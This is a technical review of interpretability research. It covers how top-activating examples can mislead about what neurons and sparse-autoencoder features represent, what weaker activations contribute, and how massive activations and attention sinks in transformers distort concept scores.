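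A neuron's strongest activations can share one theme in one dataset and a different theme in another because similar sentences have similar vectors and different datasets occupy different regions of the vector space. Suppose sentence vectors have two coordinates and the neuron is the first one. In a set of questions, those about songs lie near (3, 5), those about maths near (1, 7) and those about travel near (0, 4). In a set of encyclopedia sentences, those about dated events lie near (3, −4), those about sport near (1, −6) and those about law near (0, −3). The neuron activates most strongly on songs in the first set and on dated events in the second. Any other direction also has some cluster of similar sentences furthest along it. For example, ranking the questions by the second coordinate puts maths at the top.

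Bolukbasi and colleagues checked both parts of this account. A linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy, which confirms that they occupy different regions. To test the role of clusters, they compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the two distributions overlapped by 0.026 for neurons with a pattern and 0.010 for neurons without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small, so clustering may not be the whole cause. Annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 per direction to 1.6.

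Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. When a sentence is extreme along many directions at once, we learn more about the sentence than about any one neuron. But the illusion persisted when the group removed the most distant 1% and 10% of sentences, so outliers alone don't explain it.

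Merging the datasets before ranking would not reliably solve the problem. In pairwise comparisons between datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, the merged pair's top ten sentences would all come from one dataset, so the other dataset's pattern would not appear among them.

Using each neuron's whole range of activations gave more consistent results than using only the strongest. The group divided each neuron's activations into fifths and counted how often common words appeared in each. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths in all four datasets. If the order of the fifths were random and independent between datasets, about one pair in 13 million would show this pattern. Some BERT neurons therefore track a property across different kinds of text, even though their ten strongest examples may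 not show it.

### Does the illusion affect SAE features?

The geometric argument applies whenever vectors cluster by topic and are ranked along one direction, and both conditions hold for SAE features. An SAE computes a feature's activation as ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the model's vector, w is a learned direction and b is a constant. Activations above zero rank examples in the same order as w·x, so ReLU doesn't change which examples rank highest.

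There are still reasons to expect SAE features to do better than BERT's coordinates. Unlike random directions, SAE features are trained with a penalty on activity, which favours directions where a few tokens stand out and all others can be zero. Bricken and colleagues also drew their text from the Pile, a large mixture of sources. If the Arabic feature also fired strongly on dated events in encyclopedias, those tokens should have appeared among its activations above 5, but 98% of the tokens in that range were Arabic. For this feature, the measurement comes close to ruling out the illusion within that mixture. Sparsity alone cannot rule it out, because a sparse feature could respond to two unrelated rare topics.

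Several tests of what a feature represents don't check whether it also fires strongly on something else in unfamiliar data, which was the problem in the BERT illusion. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text, and it has the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages. This shows that the feature still responds to the bridge in unfamiliar data, but testing more examples of the bridge can't reveal what else activates it. Bricken and colleagues found closely matching features in a second transformer, with a correlation of 0.91 for Arabic script. But both transformers and the SAEs learned from the same data, so the match doesn't show how the features respond to other data.

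Templeton and colleagues came closer to showing what a feature represents, using one that seemed to respond to errors in code. They tested it on inputs built to separate the possible meanings. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, so it was not limited to typos. When they held its activation at three times its maximum while the model processed correct code, the model produced an error message.

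That last test shows that the feature can affect output in a way that fits its name. But the group fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, and values above any found in natural text are a poor guide to ordinary activations. Bricken and colleagues used a less extreme check on the explanations. They gave a language model an explanation based only on what activates a unit, then asked it to pick out the output tokens that the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Clustering among top examples from a single text collection cannot produce this agreement by itself.

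The strongest test would copy the BERT design, ranking each feature's top examples separately in several kinds of text, such as code, fiction and news, and adding random directions as a control. The control matters because Bricken and colleagues found some coherent features, which were single-token features, even in a transformer whose weights they had shuffled.

### When the concept is there and the unit is silent

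The Arabic feature also misses some Arabic text, which is a failure of sensitivity. In random examples, it missed five instances of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. When the tokenizer splits one character into two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the second. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar case, a feature that fires only on apostrophes but not on all of them. The top examples of such a feature don't show that it misses cases.

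Bricken and colleagues summarised specificity and sensitivity together by correlating each feature with its automatic label. The correlation was 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They say the base64 correlation is low mostly because the label also covers hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. A feature that appears to have low sensitivity may therefore be reliable but have too broad a label.

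Abstract concepts have no such label, and Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to quantify because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generates text similar to a feature's activating examples and measures how reliably the new text activates the feature. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or less. Spot checks confirmed that the generated text resembled the originals. A convincing explanation therefore does not guarantee sensitivity.

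Max pooling can make up for missed tokens within an input because one strong token is enough. It can't help when no token in a text activates the feature, which is the kind of failure the 2025 study counted. An inactive feature is then weak evidence that the concept is absent. If a feature almost never activates without its concept, finding it inactive multiplies the odds that the concept is present by one minus the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.5 this halves the odds, and at 0.2 it lowers them by only a fifth.

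## What do weaker activations carry?

The strongest argument against studying only a neuron's strongest activations comes from experiments that remove the neuron and measure how the network's output changes. Most of the change occurs on inputs where the neuron was not especially active. A strong activation has a larger effect than a typical weak one, but strong activations are so rare that they account for only a small part of the neuron's total effect.

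### How much of a neuron's effect comes from the top

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the activations of one ResNet-50 neuron at a time to zero. They tested each altered network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the collection of photographs it was trained on. Each neuron is one channel of the convolutional network and produces a map of activations across the image. For each neuron, they ranked the images by the average of this map.

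For each image they averaged two changes, one in accuracy and one in loss (a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability), after dividing each by the network's total over all images. The result is the neuron's impact I(x) on image x. The share of the effect that belongs to the most strongly activating fraction β of images is

TI(β) = Σ_(top β) |I(x)| / Σ_(all) |I(x)|

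If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the effect.

| Images with the highest activation | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Across all layers, an image in the top 2% of activations matters about 11 times as much as one in the bottom half. But the top 2% together explain only 10% of the effect. MILAN, a program that writes descriptions of neurons, uses only the 15 images that activate each neuron most strongly.

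These shares may understate the importance of strong activations because the formula adds up absolute values, which counts small random changes even when they cancel out. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.02 on each of the 1,000 top images, while on the other 49,000 it raises the loss by 0.001 for half and lowers it by 0.001 for the rest. The top 2% of images account for 29% of the summed absolute effect but all of the net effect.

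Averaging over the map also hides strong activations in small areas, such as the few positions that a distant dog can activate. This objection is weaker for the last block, because ResNet-50 itself averages those maps before it classifies an image. Even there, the top 2% account for only 13.6%. The shares could differ in a transformer.

### When the middle and the top identify different concepts

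A neuron's middle activations can also indicate a different concept from its highest ones. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that describe a neuron by the images that activate it most miss this weaker response to animals.

In a hypothetical version of this neuron, activations follow N(8,1) for 100 snow scenes, N(4,1) for 1,000 dog pictures and N(0,1) for 8,900 other pictures.

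| Activation | Snow scenes | Dog pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0 | 159 | 8,888 |
| 3 to 6 | 2 | 819 | 12 |
| Above 6 | 98 | 23 | 0 |

Of the pictures with activations between 3 and 6, 98% show dogs, while 81% of those with activations above 6 show snow. If a dog detector flagged every picture above a threshold, raising the threshold from 3 to 6 would therefore lower its precision from 88% to 19%.

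The same example shows that weak activations can have a large total effect without carrying a concept. If the neuron uses ReLU and its effect is proportional to its activation, the 1.2% of pictures with activations above 6 account for about 11% of the total effect, close to what Oikarinen and Weng measured for the top 2%. Dog pictures below 6 account for 46%. The unrelated pictures account for the other 43%, even though their activations are pure noise, because there are 8,900 of them.

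A concept vector can combine several neurons, so it can have a clean upper tail even if one of those neurons is mixed. Suppose a second neuron follows N(8,1) on snow scenes and N(0,1) on everything else. Subtracting its activation from the first neuron's gives scores centred on 4 for dog pictures and on 0 for all other pictures. About 79 dog pictures then score above 6, and almost no other pictures do.

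### How well can concepts explain the whole range?

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which they fit to its full range of activations:

s(x) = Σ_i w_i P(c_i | x)

Here P(c_i | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c_i. The explanation for neuron 136 begins with weights of 2.78 for snowmobile, 2.60 for ski and 1.97 for sled. If an image has a probability of 0.9 for ski and 0.5 for sled, those two terms add up to 2.60 × 0.9 + 1.97 × 0.5 ≈ 3.3.

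The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, as long as each improves the correlation with the true activations by more than 0.02 on validation images. Explanations for the last block of ResNet-50 contain four to five concepts on average.

On new images, the SigLIP version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations. The best earlier method, which uses only each neuron's top images, reached 0.19. For MLP neurons in the last block of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.17.

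Describing a neuron's whole range of activations is clearly better than describing only the top, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. The average score was 0.07, where 0 means the predictions work no better than always using the neuron's average activation and 1 means they leave the loss unchanged. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short explanation. Weaker activations therefore account for much of a neuron's effect on the network, but nobody can yet connect most of that effect to concepts.

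La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used k-means to split each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three concepts that best matched the labelled image regions. The lowest range usually got generic labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". The search returned the same kind of labels for untrained networks, so the researchers treat these labels as what the search returns when activations are random.

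| Share of neurons with generic labels | Lowest range | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, with ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161, without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

Without ReLU, activations can be negative, so values near zero fall in the middle range. Generic labels therefore go with values near zero, not with low rank. Among the weaker activations in these networks, moderate ones seem to carry particular concepts, but those closest to zero do not. The best match scores point the other way, with an average IoU of 0.27 in ResNet-18's lowest range and 0.09 in its highest, but a generic label covers so much of every picture that it overlaps with almost anything.

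In networks with ReLU, higher activation ranges often showed a more specific version of the same concept. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, but another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. By the group's admittedly subjective count, about 85% of 128 neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31% in an earlier study by Mu and Andreas that looked only at the strongest activations. Checking five ranges gives a neuron five chances to include something unrelated, so the higher figure doesn't show that weaker activations are more mixed. If each range had an independent 31% chance of being mixed, 84% of neurons would have at least one mixed range.

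### Suppressing part of a neuron's range

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues tested whether different ranges of one unit affect different concepts in language models. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream. They recorded each coordinate's activations for each class of text, such as sports or business news, and found a roughly normal distribution for each class. A class's range on a coordinate runs from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations on that coordinate.

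To erase a class, they chose the coordinates with the largest average size for that class and set each to zero whenever its value fell inside the range. For comparison, they set the same coordinates to zero on every input. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Target class, always zero | Target class, zero in range | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, zero in range |
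|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |

Restricting the change to a range removed the target class about as well as always setting the coordinates to zero, and did less damage elsewhere. It also did less harm to Llama's general text prediction, with perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) rising from 7.0 to about 8 instead of about 12. But the method is far from precise in Llama, where accuracy on the other emotions still fell from 82% to 23%.

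Much of this damage occurs because the range is wide. If another class has the same spread and its mean is one standard deviation away, 93% of its values fall inside the target's range. At three standard deviations the share is 31%, and at five it is below 1%. The abstract describes the overlap between concepts as minimal, which fits BERT better than Llama. For BERT on encyclopedia topics, the overlap was less than a quarter in 86% of comparisons between two classes. For Llama on emotions, it was less than a quarter in 4% of comparisons and more than three quarters in 42%. The researchers had fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 but not Llama, so some of the separation may come from training the models to tell these classes apart.

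The range includes about 99% of a normal class's values, so the experiment doesn't compare the tail with the bulk. Part of the benefit may come from changing fewer activations. A control that zeroed the same number of values in randomly placed ranges would show how much the location of the range matters.

The text examples more directly challenge the practice of interpreting a coordinate by its extreme values. On one Llama coordinate, typical values for science and technology news went with stories about microchips, while values near the top of the range went with stories closer to business, such as one about Wi-Fi subscription plans. The highest values for the class thus belonged to less typical examples. However, the Google model that identified these themes was given each example's position in the range, which could have influenced its answers.

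Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared residual-stream coordinates with SAE features. They scored how well a unit's activation distributions separate concepts, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, the average score on news topics rose from 0.37 for coordinates to 0.71 for an SAE with about 65,000 features, and on emotions from 0.32 to 0.45. These averages may overstate how well SAEs separate concepts, because the group gives a score of 1 to any feature whose activations all come from one concept, which would include a feature that fired only once.

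They also introduced a gentler way to erase a concept. It replaces an activation x with

(1 − π(x)) x

where π(x) is the probability that x came from the target concept if all concepts are equally common. Erasing "dog" from the invented neuron would turn an activation of 4 into almost 0 and an activation of 6 into 3. An activation of 8 would stay the same, because the method leaves values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's mean alone. The group considers its probability estimates unreliable that far out.

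The main measure was the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. On news topics, the gentler method scored 0.60 with the SAE and 0.35 with the original coordinates. Zeroing whole SAE features also scored 0.60, but it raised perplexity by 4.8, compared with 0.2 for the gentler method. On part-of-speech labels, zeroing whole features scored 0 and the gentler method scored 0.30.

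The results of an older method, AURA, weaken this evidence for concept-specific ranges. AURA shrinks all of a unit's activations by the same factor, whatever their level, and sets that factor by how well the unit distinguishes the target concept from others. It had the best accuracy difference in 14 of 25 comparisons. Much of the precision therefore seems to come from choosing the right units, while adjusting for activation level seems mainly to help keep the text fluent.

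### Tail values compared with full vectors

Matt Levinson compared extreme values with full activation vectors in two LessWrong posts. The first, *Beyond Gaussian* (late 2024), uses 24,000 sentences written by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which combine ten subjects with twelve attributes such as "in Japanese" or "in all upper case". The follow-up, *Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own*, uses the same sentences to test whether the sizes of residual-stream values can predict a sentence's subject and attribute.

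Levinson pooled the values of all coordinates into one distribution for each category and layer, then assigned each new sentence to the category that made its values most likely. A tail-only version used only the values in small secondary peaks on either side of the main distribution, often tens of values out of hundreds. In GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and in Pythia-1b, the tail-only version raised the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. It failed almost completely in the two smaller Pythia models, and the reason is still unclear.

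This is weak evidence for reading the tail of a concept score. Pooling the coordinates discards which coordinate each value came from, so the vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) look identical. A concept vector uses that information, so the "full" version is a poor stand-in for a probe that reads the full vector. Many subjects had an F1 of only 0.2 to 0.35, where guessing among ten subjects would give about 0.1. The small gain may also not come from the tail values, because the two versions used different scoring rules. The full version added up log-likelihoods, while the tail-only version averaged them and gave a fixed minimum to layers with three or fewer tail values. The posts are exploratory work on small models, and in the first post Levinson doesn't expect this kind of analysis to become a primary tool for interpretability.

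The first post also reports that pooled activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution, whereas Haider and colleagues found nearly normal distributions. Both findings can be right, because pooling coordinates with different spreads creates heavier tails. For example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 3 has a kurtosis of 4.9, although each distribution alone has a kurtosis of 3.

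### Why the top can still be enough for detection

Max pooling detects a concept from a single high-scoring token, so weaker activations can be important to the model and still add nothing to the detector. Goldberg and colleagues' test of different tail fractions δ measures detection, not how the model uses the remaining tokens.

Explaining a neuron is a different task, because a correct explanation of neuron 136 has to include dogs even if its top images show only snow. Predicting the model's output is another task, because many small effects, including some that correspond to no concept, can together outweigh a few large ones.

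Small shifts in many coordinates can add up to a large shift along a concept vector, so the nearly normal distributions in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* can be consistent with the long upper tail that Goldberg and colleagues report for in-concept scores. Suppose a few tokens are shifted by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 768 independent coordinates, in the direction of the concept vector. If the vector weights all coordinates equally, the tokens' concept scores rise by 0.2 × √768 ≈ 5.5 standard deviations.

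The findings about what happens as activations rise are harder to reconcile. La Rosa and colleagues often saw a more specific version of the same concept, while Haider and colleagues saw a drift towards a different one. The type of unit may explain part of this difference. Zero has a natural meaning after ReLU but not in the residual stream, and Oikarinen and Weng could predict residual-stream coordinates in the last block of ViT-B/16 much less well than MLP neurons (correlations of 0.15 and 0.35, respectively). But neuron 136 also comes after a ReLU, and its concept still changes between the middle and the top of its activation range.

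It is also unclear how much the bulk of a concept's scores affects the output. Oikarinen and Weng measured single neurons in a convolutional network, and their result may not apply to concept vectors in transformers. If it does, a monitor that uses only the highest scores could detect a concept reliably and still miss most of its influence on what the model does.

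## Are the largest values in a transformer evidence of any concept?

The largest activations in most language models occur at the first token of a text and barely change with the text's content. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave these activations their name and showed that some models stop working without them. But a model can depend on a value that gives an observer no information about concepts such as dogs or anger, and such a value can also distort a concept score.

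### Where they are and how large they get

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, the largest value they list is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. When the model processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output are massive. The largest value is 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

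| Model | Coordinates | Tokens that carry massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token, first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-7B, the largest values appear abruptly in the second of 32 layers and stay almost constant until layer 30. They also vary little between texts. Over 100 long passages, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, where the value largest in magnitude is negative, the mean was −1,278 and the standard deviation was 15.

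Which token comes first in a text hardly affects whether it produces massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so later in a text. A massive activation is therefore good evidence that a token comes first or is a punctuation mark. Its likelihood ratio for a concept such as "dog" is close to 1, because every text has a first token, whatever its subject.

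Massive activations don't always occur on tokens with little meaning. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found them on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models. However, a few words in example sentences don't show that the values depend on what the words mean.

Which coordinates hold the largest values depends on chance in training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds and found that no two versions shared any of their top three coordinates. That alone doesn't make the coordinates meaningless, since a "dog" neuron would also have a different number in each version. But within a version, the top three coordinates stayed the same across ten unrelated passages, which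 is stronger evidence that they don't represent a concept.

### Overwriting them with zero or with their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell from 69% to 37%, about what guessing would give. When they instead replaced the values with their averages over 100 other passages, performance hardly changed from the original model's. Performance depends on these values being large, but doesn't seem to depend on the small differences in them between texts.

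For comparison, they zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, which did no harm. This is a weak control, since changing 0.2 to 0 disturbs a vector far less than changing 2,600 to 0. Setting the largest activations to their average values is a more informative test because it keeps their size and removes only their variation.

Owen and colleagues repeated both tests on a wider range of models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

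| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Removing massive activations makes performance collapse in some models and barely affects it in others, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Replacing the activations with their average values preserved performance in almost every model, so the finding that they act as constants applies much more widely than the finding that models need them.

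Neither test directly measures whether a value indicates a concept. Zeroing a value shows whether the model needs it, while replacing it with its average shows whether its variation matters to performance on ordinary text. Averaging could miss a rare effect. If the variation mattered in only one text in 1,000 and averaging doubled that text's perplexity, overall perplexity would rise only from 5.470 to 5.474. A direct test would compare the values in texts with and without the concept, as with any other score.

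### How one huge value attracts attention

In LLaMA2 and similar models, the rescaling before attention divides each token's vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate). Suppose a token has 2,600 in one coordinate, −1,500 in another, and values of about ±0.2 in the remaining 4,094. Then

RMS = √((2,600² + 1,500² + 4,094 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.9

After the division, the two large coordinates are 55.4 and −32.0, and the rest shrink from about ±0.2 to about ±0.004. In a token without massive activations, the same ±0.2 would become ±1. The rescaling therefore makes everything specific to the word about 235 times smaller than it would be in such a token, and leaves two large numbers that are nearly the same in every text.

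A head computes keys and values from the rescaled vector, so this token always has nearly the same key, k\*, and value vector, v\*. During training, the head can learn queries that match k\*. In LLaMA2-7B, raw attention scores are mostly negative between ordinary tokens and slightly positive towards tokens with massive activations. If this token has a raw score of 1 and 100 other tokens have −5 each, it receives e¹ / (e¹ + 100e⁻⁵), or about 80% of the attention weight.

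Before the final matrix W_O, the head's output for token i has two parts:

β_i v\* + Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here β_i is the total weight on the sinks, and the sum runs over all other tokens. If β_i stays near 0.8, the first part is almost the same for every token, so it works like a constant that the model adds. Sun, Chen and colleagues separated the two parts in LLaMA2-7B and found that the first was nearly identical across tokens and very similar across prompts.

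The sink also gives a head somewhere to put its attention when no token is relevant, since the softmax weights must add up to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, calls this explanation widely discussed. The survey defines a sink as having very high attention and little information, so the observation that sinks are uninformative is partly true by definition.

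Under one formal test in the survey, a token is a sink only if it receives at least τ times the average attention, with τ sometimes set to 1,000. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1. In a text of 2,000 tokens, a sink would then have to receive at least half of all the attention.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also traces where the values come from. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP produces each massive coordinate k as roughly

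λ_k (u · x)²

where x is the rescaled token vector, u is a direction shared by all the massive coordinates, and λ_k is very large for those coordinates. The squaring means that a token twice as far along u gets a value four times as large. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text and moves it towards u. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, with a similar effect. Near the end of the network, another MLP adds values of the opposite sign and cancels the massive ones.

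*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. This order is consistent with massive activations causing sinks but doesn't prove it, and models trained without massive activations can still develop sinks.

### Giving the model an explicit constant

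If massive activations exist to supply a constant, a model that already has one shouldn't develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving every attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key k′ and value v′ that don't come from any token. They trained this model, along with a standard GPT-2 and a GPT-2 with a learned sink token at the start of each text, on about 2 billion tokens each.

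All three versions reached the same score on validation text. Only the version with explicit biases had no massive activations, and most of its attention went to the extra key. Three simpler variants failed to remove them. The first fixed k′ and v′ at zero, which provided a place for surplus attention but no constant output. The second added a constant to the output but provided no place for surplus attention. The third added a learned term to the raw attention scores. In this small model, at least, removing massive activations seems to require both a place for surplus attention and a constant output.

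Owen and colleagues confirmed that explicit biases shrink the largest activations in GPT-2. But their model with these biases did worse throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, so the "equal performance" in the original experiment holds for predicting text but may not hold for other tasks. In a LLaMA-style model with one billion parameters, the biases did not reduce the largest activation, which was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without. Combining them with a method that rescales the weights during training reduced it to 158, and average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.0%.

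Gates are a different remedy. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the output of each attention head by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token, so a head's output can be suppressed when it isn't useful. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, so this model predicted text better with both reduced.

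### Do sinks and massive activations need each other?

Qiu and colleagues also tried the gate on the value vectors, before attention averages them. The largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. They conclude that sinks can exist without massive activations. But the sink also weakened, so this experiment doesn't completely separate the two.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* separates them more clearly by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread attention sinks are.

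| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Rescale block outputs, and queries and keys instead of block inputs | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace rescaling with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Count training errors only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Add a gate to each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

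The second and third rows have sinks but almost no massive activations. In the fourth row, the largest activation is ten times its usual size, while the sink ratio is less than a third of its usual value. The table gives one figure per setting, so small differences mean little, but these differences are not small. McClendon and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, in which Chen and colleagues suppressed massive activations and the sinks persisted.

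The model in the third row does not divide by the root mean square, the step that turns a huge value into a constant key in the derivation above, yet sinks are more common in it than in the standard design. Massive activations are therefore only one way to create a sink, and ordinary models seem to use it because their design makes it easy. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence on gates covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens and models of up to 15 billion parameters, smaller than what developers now deploy.

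A model can have strong attention sinks without a huge coordinate, or a coordinate of 38,000 with few sinks, so anyone measuring concept scores needs to check for each separately.

### Patches and registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no first word, but many also have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found fewer than four per image in large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, an image model from Meta. As in language models, they occur at fixed coordinates and have nearly constant values, and setting them to zero in CLIP greatly reduces accuracy while setting them to their averages does not. But the patches where they occur differ from image to image. Su and colleagues describe the sinks in vision transformers as background patches with little information.

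MAE, a third image model, has a coordinate that is large on every patch but no massive activations in the version they examined.

Darcet and colleagues (2023) added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the patches of each image. Attention maps became smoother and the models did better on downstream tasks. Darcet and colleagues suggested that registers collect information about the whole image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun, Chen and colleagues found all the massive activations on one of the four registers. That register also received most of the summary token's attention in the last layer.

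They then replaced every register's vector, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images. Classification accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest of four models and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. Accuracy should have dropped more if the classifier relied on information about the particular image in the registers. The registers could still hold information that the model also has elsewhere, so a probe might predict an image's class from a register the model doesn't need.

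These patches are a particular problem for concept scores because a researcher cannot know in advance which patch of sky in a photograph will have a massive activation. With text, the researcher can drop the first token of every input.

### When large values do carry information

Most of the results that seem to contradict this concern different kinds of large values. An outlier dimension, for example, is a coordinate that is large on many tokens, not just a few. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for coordinates that exceed 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of the layers. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a massive-activation coordinate.

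Rudman and colleagues (2023) found that in language models fine-tuned for classification, the value of a single outlier dimension could be enough to do the task with little loss of accuracy. A very large coordinate can therefore be informative, but its size need not be what makes it informative. Suppose a coordinate is 48 ± 1 on positive film reviews and 52 ± 1 on negative ones. A threshold at 50 sorts about 98% of the reviews correctly, and a threshold at 0 would do equally well if the two averages were −2 and 2.

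Macocco and colleagues (2025) traced outlier dimensions in the last layer to a rule of thumb for predicting frequent words. The values therefore have a function, which is to provide a default guess about the next word that the rest of the vector can override. An observer would learn little about the subject of the text from a high value.

Jin and colleagues (2025) found unusually large values in queries and keys, though not in value vectors. Disrupting them harmed tasks that depend on information in the prompt much more than it harmed recall of facts from training. This is evidence that the model needs these values to use its context, but it doesn't show that a particular large value signals what the context contains. Similarly, LLaMA2-7B collapses without coordinate 1415, but that doesn't show that the coordinate represents anything.

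### How a massive activation gets into a concept score

If the residual stream has 2,000 in some coordinate and the concept vector has 0.01 there, that coordinate adds

2,000 × 0.01 = 20

to the concept score, whatever the input says. And 0.01 is not an unusually large component. In a vector of length 1 with 4,096 coordinates, a component typically measures about 0.016. Along a random direction, an ordinary token in LLaMA2-7B would score only a few tenths. If the component is −0.01, the same value subtracts 20, and max pooling never sees it.

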